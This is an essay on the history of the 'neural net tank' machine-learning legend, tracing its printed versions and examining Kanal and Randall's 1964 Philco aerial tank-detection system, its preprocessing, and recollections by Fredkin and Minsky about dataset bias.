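# Kanal and Randall's 1964 tank-recognition work and the neural-net tank legend

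## The tank story and its printed versions

The tank story is a cautionary tale about machine learning. An army, usually the American one, trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. (A neural network is a system of many simple units joined by connections. Its builders adjust the connections until it gives the right answers on a set of examples, rather than writing rules for it.) The network does very well on the first photographs but no better than chance on a new set. The photographers had taken the pictures with tanks in one kind of weather and the pictures without tanks in another, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Lecturers and textbook writers have repeated the story since at least the early 1990s, and hardly any of them name a source.

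In the early 1960s Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, working at the electronics company Philco, built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs for an agency of the US Army, and they published a paper on it in 1964. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, collected about two dozen versions of the tank story for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and concludes that the failure they describe probably never happened. Gwern traces the story to a talk in the 1960s at which the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested that a real tank-finding network had merely learned to separate bright pictures from dim ones, a suggestion nobody followed up. Gwern's best guess is that Fredkin was questioning Kanal and Randall's research.

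Gwern calls the story "definitely not real as usually told", but says only that such a failure "probably" never happened at all.

### How the story goes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) tells the now-standard version of the story. The US Army wants to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and train a network on half of each group until it outputs "yes" for all 50 tank pictures and "no" for all 50 others. The network also classifies the 100 photographs they held back correctly. They deliver it to the Pentagon, which soon returns it, complaining that it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the plain forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks.

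The photographs kept back make up a held-out test, a test on examples that nobody used to design or train the classifier, and it is meant to catch overfitting. A network with enough adjustable connections can fit the peculiarities of its training examples, in the extreme case by memorising each one, and what it has learned then doesn't help it classify new pictures. The researchers in Yudkowsky's version could rule this out, because a network that had only memorised its training photographs would have classified the 100 new ones at random. The chance of getting them all right that way is 1 in 2^100, less than one in 10^30.

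The network in the story failed because of dataset bias, meaning that the examples were collected in a way that let an irrelevant property separate the classes. Suppose the network has learned only to answer "tank" whenever a picture is dim. That rule scores 100% on both the training half and the held-out half of the original 200 photographs, because the researchers split a single collection and weather matches the presence of tanks in both halves. Suppose the Pentagon then photographs tanks and empty forest in the same mix of weather, with a fraction *c* of each group under cloud. The rule is right about a fraction *c* of the tank pictures and a fraction 1 − *c* of the empty ones. If the two groups are equal in size, the overall score is (*c* + 1 − *c*)/2, or one half, whatever the value of *c*. Holding back more of the original photographs would not have exposed the fault. Only pictures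 from another collection could, and in the story those come from the Pentagon.

Yudkowsky draws the general lesson that past success gives no statistical guarantee of future success once the real problems differ in context from the training problems. He used it in an argument with Bill Hibbard, who had proposed teaching machines to value human happiness by training them on human expressions. Yudkowsky also writes that he had never found an original source and that the parable "might or might not be fact".

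### The versions in order

As far as anyone has traced, the story appeared on television before it appeared in print. Virginia Tech's computer science department prepared an outline for *The Machine That Changed the World*, a history of computing that the Boston station WGBH made with the BBC. The outline lists "Selective training - tank recognition failure" under the fourth episode. Gwern dates the broadcast to 8 November 1991 and the listing for Plex's *The Thinking Machine* (1991) to 7 December. Gwern also infers that the teller was Hubert Dreyfus, the Berkeley philosopher and long-standing critic of AI. That is likely, given what Dreyfus published the next year, but the episode also interviewed the MIT computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who is also known to have told a tank story.

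The earliest full text of the story in print is by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*. They call it "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the neural-network approach to AI) and set it "in the early days of the perceptron", Frank Rosenblatt's trainable network of the late 1950s. In their version, the tanks stand in sunshine. The network does well on pictures held out from training, but when the researchers take more pictures in the same woods "just to make sure", it fails on those. Someone finally notices that it has learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without.

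The brothers used the story to argue that when a network sorts new cases in an unexpected way, one can equally well say that it failed to generalise or that it was working with a different definition of the category all along. They had made the same argument, in nearly the same sentences but without the tanks, in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988). So the story entered their writing between 1988 and 1992, as an illustration of a conclusion they already held. They may have known it earlier, but nothing in how they use it suggests that they had looked into an incident.

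Hubert Dreyfus printed the story a second time in 1992, in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, without the words "the legend of". Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who looked for the story's source, pointed out this difference in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). The book also has "the early days of this work" instead of "the early days of the perceptron", and in it the army photographs its tanks "on a later day", which sets up the ending. Both texts date from 1992, so it is hard to be certain which wording came first, but Dreyfus presented the story as legend in one and as history in the other, without a citation in either.

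Two versions from 1994 come from people who did not object to neural networks. Fernando Pereira of AT&T Bell Laboratories put one in brackets at the end of a message to the RISKS Digest (1994), an electronic forum on computer hazards, during a discussion of whether a bank could hide racial discrimination in lending inside a trained network. In his version, researchers at a US defence contractor train a network that fails on new images from the client because it had learned a difference in average intensity. He does not mention weather. That is closer to Fredkin's remark about bright and dim pictures than anything in Dreyfus. Pereira asks whether anyone knows if it happened or if it is just "urban folklore". The chemists Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell tell the other version in a tutorial on the analysis of mass spectra. Their tanks are in the sun, as in Dreyfus, and they cite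 the BBC programme *Horizon* as their source. Either *Horizon* told the story separately or the chemists had half-remembered the 1991 series.

Neil Fraser's 1998 web page "Neural Network Follies" sets the story in the 1980s and reverses the weather of earlier versions, putting the tanks under cloud. Fraser gives the project a budget, a purpose (the Pentagon wants each of its own tanks to carry a camera that spots threats) and figures: 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without, with half of each locked in a vault. Yudkowsky's 2008 version has the same counts, split and clouds. So does a textbook on computer architecture by Linda Null and Julia Lobur, first published in 2003, which also ends on Fraser's joke about the authorities becoming the "proud owner" of a machine that recognises sunny days. Fraser warned that the story might be apocryphal. Null and Lobur drop that qualifier, as Dreyfus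 did between his two texts, and write that the US military carried out a project exactly like the one they describe.

Later tellers changed the story further. In notes for a 2002 lecture at Rice University, it is about unmanned American tanks in the 1991 Gulf War, which were trained on glamour shots of friendly tanks and blurry spy photographs of enemy ones and start "firing like crazy" on hazy days. In Gordon Rugg's 2007 statistics primer, NATO researchers are embarrassed at a live demonstration. Blay Whitby calls the story an urban myth in his 2012 beginner's guide to AI, and in his version the network relies on the angle of the shadows. Tomaso Poggio of MIT told it as a parable to the *New York Times* in 2017, when the paper was reporting on a Stanford program that was claimed to detect sexual orientation from faces. In his version the network separates American tanks from Russian ones.

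| Version | When it happened | Whose project | Photographs | What the network had learned | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Early days of the perceptron | "The army" | Woods with and without half-hidden tanks | Shadows; tanks in sunshine | Researchers' new pictures of the same woods |
| Pereira in the RISKS Digest, 1994 | No date | US defence contractor | Scenes with tanks in vegetation | Average intensity | Client's new images |
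| Goodacre and colleagues, 1994 | No date | No army named | Forest scenes with and without tanks | Weather; tanks in sunshine | A new set of pictures |
| Fraser, 1998 | 1980s | Pentagon | 100 of tanks behind trees, 100 of trees | Colour of the sky; tanks under cloud | A second set that the Pentagon commissioned |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Gulf War, 1991 | US military | Posed pictures of friendly tanks, spy shots of enemy ones | Blue sky and sharpness | Field trial with armed vehicles |
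| Rugg, 2007 | No date | NATO researchers | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sun against grey steppe | Live demonstration to the military |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | No date | US Army | 100 of camouflaged tanks, 100 of forest | Weather; tanks under cloud | Pentagon's own tests |
| Whitby, 2012 | No date | A research team | An army range, with tanks in the morning and empty after lunch | Angle of the shadows | Program answered "tank" when a dune hid the whole tank |
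| Poggio, 2017 | No date | US Army | American and Russian tanks | Brightness; American tanks in sunshine | Analysts noticed later |

Chris Brew stated in 2017 that he had heard the story in 1984 "with pigeons instead of neural nets". This is weak evidence, because it is a 33-year-old memory of something spoken. If it is right, the version he heard is older than everything in the table. The story would then have been circulating well before the broadcast, and tellers could already change the learner as easily as the weather.

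### What the disagreements prove

The discrepancies show that the tellers had no stable source to check against, since a report would have settled details such as sun or cloud. There are also fewer independent versions than there appear to be. Fraser, Null and Lobur, and Yudkowsky agree so closely on the counts and the sequence of events that they almost certainly depend on one another or on a common text, and Goodacre's sunshine may well go back to Dreyfus by way of television. Agreement among related versions is not evidence of whether the event took place. The AI Incident Database catalogues the tale among real failures as *Incident 29*, with the label "potentially apocryphal", but adds no independent evidence.

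Gwern treats the variation between versions, along with the missing citations, as a mark of urban legend. The tale also has a neat reversal, a moral, a respected institution and a friend-of-a-friend source, which are other marks of one. Gwern argues that a true story can usually be traced through citations to some obscure document, often quite different from the popular version but recognisable as the original.

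But stories about true events get garbled too. Gwern mentions a legend that the founders of AI thought a single graduate student could solve computer vision in a summer, and traces it to a distorted reading of the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which had asked for ten men and two months. An account Minsky gave WGBH in 1990 fits the legend much better. His vision project was going badly, so for one summer he put a beginner, Gerald Sussman, in charge of it. Sussman was a freshman, and Minsky complained that people who retold the story had turned him into a graduate student. They had changed the details and exaggerated the moral, but the story still came from a real event. Contradictions between versions of the tank story are therefore poor evidence that nothing happened, since retellings of a real event would contradict each other in much the same way.

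The lack of witnesses is better evidence that the story was made up. Kaufman gave three reasons for thinking so: the earliest sources already call it a legend, it flatters the listener at the expense of experts, and nobody from the many projects of this kind had come forward to correct it. He assumed that the event, if real, would have happened five to ten years before the 1992 paper. (A commenter on the forum LessWrong had proposed a data collection at Fort Carson in November 1993, which is too late for a story already in print in 1992.) In 2017 another commenter sent him Kanal and Randall's paper, and he added a note that people had been working on the problem much earlier than he had thought. This weakens his third reason, because witnesses to a failure in the 1980s would probably have turned up on the internet, whereas one in the early 1960s would have had few witnesses, many of whom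 would not have lived to read about it online. Fredkin had in fact already written to Yudkowsky in 2013 to say that the story came from him.

The Dreyfus brothers' dating of the story to the "early days of the perceptron" matters for the same reason. Of the printed versions in the table, theirs is the earliest and the only one set when Kanal and Randall were at work. Later tellers seem to have moved the story closer to their own time, which would explain Fraser's 1980s setting and the Gulf War setting.

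### Whether to go on telling it

Gwern advises dropping the story because it is probably false and because it exaggerates dataset bias, which is a real problem. Programmers now routinely even out the brightness of images before training, and they train on copies that have been randomly darkened, cropped or recoloured. Large collections come from so many cameras and places that a simple trick seldom works across all of them. A heat map, which shows the parts of an image that most influence the answer, would quickly reveal that a network was ignoring the tank. Gwern cites 2011 work by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros in which a car detector trained on one image collection fell from 57% accuracy to 36% on another. That loss is real but far smaller than the collapse to chance in the story. Gwern thinks people should worry more about systems that pursue a badly specified goal, a fault that better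 data cannot repair.

One of the real cases in Gwern's own list closely resembles the tank story. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had a project to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens sat in vials, sorted into boxes by class, and student workers photographed them in alcohol, one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol, and they differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well until a heat map showed that it was relying on the bubbles rather than the insects. As in the tank story, each class was photographed on a different day, and held-out photographs from the same sessions would have had the same bubbles. Gwern can fairly reply that an ordinary diagnostic caught the mistake. But Dietterich had made it despite knowing the tank story, and he called it "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". His remedy was to randomise the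 order of photography even when you don't know what you are controlling for, which is more useful to a student than the tank story.

Recent work is less favorable to Gwern's view of how common such cues are. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) describes an earlier survey of eight agricultural image collections. In six of them, a classifier could beat chance using patches that were mostly background. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to a controlled version of the tank story. They assigned each of the thousand classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, one of 22 settings for JPEG compression, which leaves traces in the pixels that people do not notice. Then they varied the probability that a picture received its class's setting rather than a random one,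 and trained a network on each version. As this probability rose, the networks relied more on the compression traces, so their accuracy rose on test pictures compressed by the same scheme and fell on the original test pictures.

They had planted that link themselves, and weak links did no noticeable harm. In ImageNet as it stands, the association between class and compression is only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The natural association between subject and camera settings was stronger, about 0.26, in a collection of some 40 million web photographs. Football pictures there, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Networks trained on a subset with a weaker association recognised objects best, and those trained on a subset with a stronger one did worst. So size and variety do not remove such cues as thoroughly as Gwern expected. Random changes to the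 training pictures work better. A combination of colour shifts, blurring and conversion to grey cut the networks' sensitivity to these traces by a large factor. The heat map is the doubtful safeguard here, since it depends on a person recognising the wrong cue, and people can't see a compression setting as they can a bubble.

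## What Kanal and Randall built and reported

Philco's tank detector came out of a study of imagery screening for the US Army laboratory at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. Reconnaissance aircraft bring back more film than people can look through. In imagery screening, a machine discards the empty frames and leaves the rest to a human photointerpreter. The Philco engineers wanted the machine to find small military targets, such as armoured vehicles and artillery, quickly and reliably, but not to interpret anything.

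Three documents describe the work. T. J. Harley and four colleagues, including Kanal, wrote the report *Semi-Automatic Imagery Screening Research Study and Experimental Investigation* (1962). Kanal and Randall published the tank experiment in *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (1964) and also presented their target-detection work in Los Angeles that August. Harley, Kanal and Randall explained the thinking behind the design in *System Considerations for Automatic Imagery Screening* (1968). The 1968 paper is the most detailed, but nearly all its numbers describe a hypothetical machine for field use, not results from 1964.

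### From photograph to decision

For their 1964 experiment, Kanal and Randall used small aerial images, some of tanks and some of ground without tanks. They first applied a Laplacian, an operation that compares each point of an image with its neighbours, so that edges and spots stand out and uniform areas disappear. They then converted the result to black and white, making each point a 1 or a 0.

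The classifier worked on these ones and zeros in two layers. The first divided the target area into small overlapping patches, or feature blocks. Each block had its own discriminant function, a formula that turns measurements into a score. In the simplest (linear) kind, each point *x* in the block has a weight *w*, and the score is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ.

If the score passed a set level, the block's output was 1, meaning that the patch looked like the matching part of a tank. Otherwise the output was 0. The second layer did the same with the blocks' outputs instead of the points, and its result was the decision on the whole image. A block that usually covered a revealing part of the tank could therefore have more weight than one that covered plain ground beside it.

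Gwern found no mention of a failure in the 1964 paper, and lists the number of images as one of its similarities to the tank story. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither his recollection nor the 1968 paper repeats the 1964 sample counts or error rates, so it is hard to know how well the method worked.

### Why they used blocks

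Harley, Kanal and Randall's 1968 example has a target area of 12 by 25 feet and a resolution of one foot, which makes 300 points. A linear discriminant function needs one weight for each point. A quadratic function can also take account of pairs of points, for instance where a bright point matters only if another one beside it is dark. There are 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs, which explains the example's figure of close to 45,000 coefficients.

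The designers have to estimate each of those coefficients from sample images, and armies seldom have many photographs of enemy tanks. With few samples the estimates are noisy, so a quadratic function, though more powerful, may do worse on new images than a linear one. This problem is called overfitting, though Kanal and Randall don't use the term.

Kanal and Randall proposed splitting the points into small groups, a method they had first described some years earlier. Commercial machines for reading print used similar techniques, recognising a character's separate strokes before identifying the character. Nobody could list the "strokes" of a tank in advance, but Kanal and Randall thought it realistic to assume that its distinguishing features would lie within small areas. They proposed 27 blocks of 5 by 6 points, each overlapping its neighbours by about half. (Blocks of that size fit the target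 area as three rows of nine.) Each block then needs only 30 weights, and the same tank images serve for all 27 blocks, because every image contains one example of each. The second layer needs another 27 weights. They estimated that the whole task was roughly equal to designing one linear function with 57 inputs (30 plus 27), compared with 300 inputs for the undivided target.

They set the second layer's weights using a second, independent set of samples. A block's function tends to perform better on the images used to design it than on new ones, and this advantage is larger for some blocks than others. Reusing those images would have given too much weight to the blocks that best fit chance details.

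Kanal and Randall treated the blocks' decisions as independent because the decisions came from different areas of the target. This step in their argument is weak, since neighbouring blocks share about half their points and a change in the light affects all 27 blocks at once. If lighting differed between the tank samples and the others, many blocks could each pick up a little of the difference, and the second layer would add it together.

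### In what sense it was a neural network

A linear discriminant function followed by a cut-off is a threshold logic unit, a device that adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum passes a set level. Rosenblatt built his perceptrons from the same kind of unit. The Philco classifier was therefore structured as a layered neural network, and Kanal described it that way in 1991. Like the early layers of modern convolutional networks, it processed small overlapping patches of an image, but each Philco block had its own weights, whereas convolutional networks apply the same weights to every patch.

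The Philco system differed from a perceptron in how it got its weights. A perceptron's builders run the examples through it repeatedly and adjust the weights as they go. Harley, Kanal and Randall saw little point in such "learning machines" for their problem. If all the samples are available from the start, they argued, going through them repeatedly can at best arrive at an answer that a suitable calculation could have produced in one operation. Many of the learning procedures then on offer would, if they ran for ever, end up at essentially the linear function that the statistician R. A. Fisher had devised. Its weights come from the formula

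**w** = **S**⁻¹(**m**₁ − **m**₂),

where **m**₁ and **m**₂ are the average measurements of the two classes, and **S** is a table of how the measurements vary together within a class. Iterative methods also required the equipment of the day to store every pattern and call it up again on each pass. The authors allowed an exception for samples that arrive one by one, or whose statistics change over time.

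This was a good argument about a single linear layer. It applies less well to training several layers together, where no such formula exists. Much of the power of modern networks comes from training layers together, but in the early 1960s nobody had a dependable way to do it, so Kanal and Randall lost little by designing each layer separately.

The detector had the structure of a neural network, but its weights came from statistical estimation. It could still have the fault in the tank story, because Fisher's formula produces the weights that best separate the two groups of samples. If the weather best separates them, the weights will reflect the weather. Fernando Pereira made the same point in the RISKS Digest about any decision model fitted to data.

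### How good it had to be

The 1968 paper plots the scores from one block's discriminant function, first for the samples used in its design and then for independent test samples. Performance on the design samples made errors look considerably rarer than they were. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962), published in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, had already treated designing a recognition machine and testing it on different samples as two distinct stages. The Philco team understood the danger of overfitting, but testing on separate samples would not have exposed dataset bias.

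They also had an unusually strict idea of success. Their example frame covers 1,000 by 1,000 feet, or a million points, and the machine has to make a decision at each one. A tank can face any way, and the detection logic tolerates a rotation of only about three degrees either side, so the machine must try 60 orientations. It must also look for 100 kinds of target. That comes to

1,000,000 × 60 × 100 = 6 billion

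decisions for each frame. The authors wanted no more than one false alarm in 100 frames, because they expected a photointerpreter to search the whole of any frame that the machine had flagged. The permitted error rate is therefore about one in 600 billion decisions.

The results researchers usually published were far too poor to meet this standard. A detector that is right about 99.9% of empty positions would raise six million false alarms in every frame. Even with one type of target in one orientation, it would raise a thousand. The authors concluded that results of 90, 95 or "even 99.9 percent correct recognition" more often than not show that a technique does not suit the problem. This applies to their own work too, since a high score on small images of tanks and empty ground could have been genuine and still far below what a usable machine needed.

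Kanal and Randall calculated how large a convincing test would need to be. The specification required the machine to find 95% of targets without cover or camouflage, which would have excluded the half-hidden tanks of the story. A machine that only just misses this standard has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or a little under 5%, of finding 59 targets in a row, so 59 straight successes would confirm the standard with 95% confidence. If the machine missed one target, the test would need 93. Testing for false alarms would take about 300 empty frames if the machine made no mistakes, and 475 if it made one.

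A general-purpose computer could not have run such a test, because at a microsecond per point it would have needed about 21 days for one frame. Kanal and Randall favoured special electronics that examined all 100 target types in parallel and, they estimated, could finish a frame in six seconds. Even that would have meant ten hours of processing for each hour of flight. For the test itself they proposed a slower prototype, not yet built, that would process a frame a minute. In 1968, four years after their experiment, they did not think that small trials could establish how a system would perform in the field.

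### Brightness, contrast and shadow

A common form of the Laplacian takes four times the value of a point and subtracts the values of the four points next to it. If the centre is 60 and each neighbour is 50, the result is 4 × 60 − 200 = 40. If the whole picture becomes brighter by 30, the result is still 4 × 90 − 320 = 40, but if every value doubles, the result doubles to 80. In general, when each value *v* becomes *av* + *b*, *b* cancels and the result is multiplied by *a*.

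The next step depends on how the designers convert the result to black and white. The table compares two possible rules, using made-up values. A point becomes 1 if its Laplacian is above the threshold.

| Case | Centre | Neighbours | Laplacian | Threshold of 50 | Threshold of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 60 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 added everywhere | 90 | 80, 80, 80, 80 | 40 | 0 | 1 |
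| All values doubled | 120 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Bare ground at the corner of a shadow | 60 | 60, 60, 30, 30 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Bare ground without a shadow | 60 | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a fixed threshold of 50, doubling the contrast changes the black-and-white picture. If one group of photographs had more contrast than the other, its images would contain more ones, and a discriminant function could use that difference to tell the groups apart. A threshold of zero would avoid this problem, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, and so would a threshold that rose and fell with each photograph's contrast. But with a threshold of zero, the slightest film grain on even ground could turn a 0 into a 1. The Laplacian is very sensitive to noise, according to a University of Edinburgh guide to image processing, so people often smooth an image before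 applying it. Gwern calls the 1964 description of this step "somewhat opaque", and it is uncertain which rule Kanal and Randall followed.

The Laplacian removes a constant added across the image, but stronger sunlight multiplies the light from every patch of ground. Photographic film darkens roughly with the logarithm of the exposure, so if a scanner measures darkness on that scale, doubling the light adds a constant, which the Laplacian removes. If the scanner measures how much light passes through the film, the change remains a multiplication. The 1968 design used a flying-spot scanner, which shines a moving point of light through the film, so multiplication seems more likely unless the electronics corrected for it.

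Shadows survive under either rule, because a shadow has an edge and a Laplacian picks out edges. If the tank images came from a sunny day and the others from an overcast one, the black-and-white versions would still differ, and the tank's shadow would add to the difference. The Dreyfus brothers' version of the story, which depends on shadows, could therefore have happened to a system with this preprocessing. Fredkin's version, with a bright picture and a dim one, is much harder to reconcile with that preprocessing.

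The task also gave some protection. The networks in the story classify whole photographs, whereas a screening machine has to find the tank within a frame. A frame's overall brightness is the same throughout the search, so a detector that responded to it would signal a tank everywhere or nowhere, and anyone who ran it over a complete frame would have noticed at once. Kanal and Randall's 1964 experiment used small separate images, so this protection would have applied only if they had taken tanks and empty ground from the same photographs.

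*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* is firmer on the question near the beginning than it is later. Gwern first writes that the researchers "could not have run into the issue" because they had constructed their data correctly. Later, Gwern says only that it is not clear that the method could have fitted overall brightness, given the conversion to black and white. Gwern adds that the aircraft seem to have flown too low for clouds to appear in the pictures, and that the lighting looks similar throughout and may have been controlled.

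The second judgement is better, but it is wrong about which step gives the protection. The Laplacian protects against a change in brightness, and the later conversion to black and white does not do so by itself. If a threshold of 55 is applied directly to the original picture in the table, the centre becomes 1 and its neighbours 0, but if the picture is first brightened by 30, all five points become 1. Low flight doesn't rule out an effect from clouds either, since clouds above the aircraft also remove shadows on the ground. Similar lighting in both groups of images would be a real answer, but Gwern infers this from how the pictures look, which is too little evidence to support "could not".

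The Philco engineers had considered brightness by 1962. In their project's report that year, Harley and colleagues wrote that the Laplacian "eliminates absolute brightness scale", along with the gradual changes of shade across a picture that are of little use in screening. Gwern wonders whether Fredkin's question prompted Kanal and Randall to report results on black-and-white images in 1964. It may have, but they didn't need the prompt, because their project already had a method for removing brightness.

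## What Kanal, Fredkin and Minsky remembered

Gwern found no document from the 1960s in which anyone questions a tank detector's photographs. The evidence that someone did comes from later recollections. Kanal wrote about the Philco project in 1991, Marvin Minsky described a failed tank detector on video in 2011, and Fredkin described his own remark in an email in 2013. Kanal had built a detector and Fredkin had listened to a talk about one. Minsky did not claim to have seen the failure he described.

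### Kanal's foreword

Kanal's account is in his foreword to *Artificial Neural Networks and Statistical Pattern Recognition*, a 1991 collection, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes it at length. He dates the design to 1962 and 1963. Rosenblatt and two colleagues had written a paper on training networks of several layers, but Kanal found it "murky indeed", so he and Randall looked for a systematic method of their own. On the tank project it "worked well enough in practice" that the Army agency paying for the work classified the final reports, although the project had been open until then. The money promised for an electronic machine then went to a group working on coherent optical filtering. (In that method, laser light passes through a photograph and then through a filter made from a sample target, and bright spots appear wherever the two match.)

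Kanal knew first-hand that the Army had classified the reports and that the funding had ended. He is less reliable on why the Army classified them, because he was inferring the agency's motives and his explanation made his work look good. An army might well keep a study of detecting armoured vehicles secret whatever the results. He mentions no failure, and he would have been among the first to hear if the Army had found one. But if the photographs had a bias that nobody noticed, he would still have remembered the work as a success.

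Kanal's explanation for why the sponsor stopped paying is better supported than the possibility that the detector didn't work, because the competing optical systems were real. The electronics show WESCON scheduled a live demonstration of optical data processing for August 1964, according to the programme in GRID-Bulletin's *WESCON '64* (1964). Harley, Kanal and Randall also argued against optical systems at length in their 1968 paper, which Ashok Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). They conceded that an optical system compares a reference pattern with every position in a frame at once, but objected that something still has to scan the output to decide which bright spots count, and that the system handles only one target type in one orientation at a time. At a microsecond per point, a frame would take an hour and forty minutes, compared with six seconds for their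 electronic machine. They also thought a filter made from a single example of a target was "just not adequate".

### Fredkin's email

Fredkin emailed Yudkowsky on 26 February 2013. Yudkowsky posted part of the email on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*, where readers had been looking for the story's source. Fredkin writes that the story of the two pictures of a field "comes from me". About half a century earlier he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where someone gave a paper on how "a random net could be trained to detect the tanks". At the end he stood up and said that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day, and the picture of the same field without tanks on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

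Gwern calls this a question, but Fredkin describes a two-part comment. He observed that the pictures differed in brightness, and he guessed that the network was using the difference. The audience could have checked only the first part by looking at the pictures. If Fredkin remembered correctly, the speaker had shown them a badly matched pair, whatever the network had learned from it.

Fredkin does not name the speaker or mention a reply. Gwern argues that the field was small and Fredkin knew many people in it, so he would have heard if anyone had proved him right, and would have said so. This inference is reasonable, but Gwern also claims that secrecy prevented Kanal and Randall from defending their system, and the same secrecy could have kept news of a failure from Fredkin.

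Fredkin also claims that people telling the story in the 1990s had got it from him, which he couldn't have known. He could remember making the remark, and perhaps repeating it to friends, but the story they told could have come from a similar incident elsewhere.

### Minsky's video

Minsky recorded his version in January 2011, in Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*. He starts with a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron to distinguish scores of Bach's chorales from scores of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that one set had a single whole note in a bottom corner of each page, where the other usually had four quarter notes. The friend checked the data and told him he had guessed right.

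Minsky goes on to say that a "similar thing" happened at an American research institution. A perceptron built for military purposes learned to separate forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from scenes without them, and got every picture right. A few hours later the researchers were embarrassed to discover that the two rolls of film "had been developed differently". One set of pictures was slightly darker, and the perceptron was measuring the total light.

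In the chorale story, Minsky found the trick himself and the friend confirmed it. He plays no such part in the tank story and, as Gwern points out, doesn't name the institution, people, date or branch of the military. The video is good evidence that Minsky believed a tank detector had failed in this way, but weak evidence that one did. The chorale story is also a memory, but it is better evidence that early perceptrons could be misled by an irrelevant difference between two sets of pictures.

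Minsky may have based his story on the Stanford Research Institute's MINOS project. *Programming Paradigms*, a 1989 magazine column, mentions evidence that he had visited the institute in the 1960s and knew about MINOS, whose military brief the columnist paraphrases as spotting tanks in aerial photographs. Tom White recalled in 2017 that Minsky had told a version of the story in MIT classes about twenty years earlier, and that the results were supposedly classified. The Army did classify Kanal's reports, but someone could easily have added secrecy to a military story without knowing that.

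Minsky (2011), in *Why we should publish failures in AI research*, complained that AI researchers hardly ever publish failures, because they might lose the company paying for the work. This would explain why a real incident left no paper, and a search of published papers, which is most of what anyone has been able to do, would probably miss it.

### The talk in Los Angeles

Kanal and Randall did give a talk in Los Angeles. They published their 1964 paper through the Association for Computing Machinery's national conference in Philadelphia, but they were also on the programme at WESCON. GRID-Bulletin lists their "Target Detection in Aerial Photography" in a pattern recognition session at the Statler Hilton Hotel on the morning of Wednesday 26 August 1964. That was 48 and a half years before Fredkin's email, which fits "about half a century".

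The subject fits too, and there were probably few such talks. J. K. Hawkins of Philco's Californian branch organised the session. According to its introduction, real images had "enjoyed little favor" in pattern-recognition studies because they contained so much data. Fredkin would also have had a reason to attend, since he had founded Information International, which worked on digitising images, partly for the military. Gwern places the company in Los Angeles, but it began in Massachusetts and moved later, so Fredkin may have been visiting. No record shows that he attended.

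Fredkin's description of a random net is harder to match to Kanal and Randall's system. In a random net, such as Rosenblatt's perceptron, the units are connected to randomly chosen points of the picture. Kanal and Randall used a regular arrangement of patches and calculated the weights by formula. In their abstract they call the method a "two-level statistical decision procedure" and mention neither networks nor training, so Kanal's audience in 1964 probably heard a talk about statistics. Kanal described the system as layers of threshold units in 1991, when neural networks were back in fashion and he was introducing a book about them.

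The two pictures of one field are a smaller problem. Kanal and Randall's abstract describes finding targets anywhere in aerial photographs and reports "impressive results on independent test samples", which implies many more than two images. But a speaker might well have shown one picture with tanks and one without as an illustration, and a listener would remember those.

Kanal and Randall could have answered Fredkin's objection on the spot, though Gwern assumes they couldn't have known whether he was right. The Laplacian was part of their project by 1962, so in August 1964 they could have told him that their classifier never received a picture's overall brightness. A remark at WESCON would also have come too late to prompt them to use the Laplacian. Gwern suggests that Fredkin may have prompted it, but that would require an earlier talk, and Gwern doesn't identify one.

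If Fredkin was right about the random net, he heard someone other than Kanal or Randall. But he may have merged several talks. In the same session as Kanal and Randall's talk, three engineers from Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory compared their own ways of choosing points in an image with a perceptron's random choice. The day before, Roger Stafford of Philco had spoken about layered networks that change their weights after each wrong answer. Someone who heard all three talks might later have remembered a single talk about a random net trained to find tanks. This would reconcile the email with the programme, but the same reasoning could support almost any candidate, because a large conference usually has some talk that can supply the missing detail.

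### Gwern's reconstruction

Gwern joins these recollections into a sequence that ends with the printed story. The evidence for the steps is very uneven.

| Step | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Kanal and Randall give a talk around 1960–1963, and Fredkin attends | They spoke in Los Angeles in August 1964; Fredkin remembers a tank talk there | That these were the same talk |
| Fredkin objects that the network may have learned brightness | His email, about 50 years later | That he was objecting to Philco's detector |
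| The objection goes unanswered | Fredkin mentions no reply | That there was none |
| People repeat the objection until it becomes a fact | None | The whole step |
| Kanal and Randall don't correct the rumour, because the Army has classified the work and the project has ended | Kanal's foreword, on the secrecy and the funding | That they knew of a rumour and would have answered it |
| Tellers invent an ending in which the error comes to light | The printed versions have different endings | That the earliest version had no ending |
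| Dreyfus prints the story and fixes its form | His two texts of 1992, and later versions that resemble them | How it reached him |

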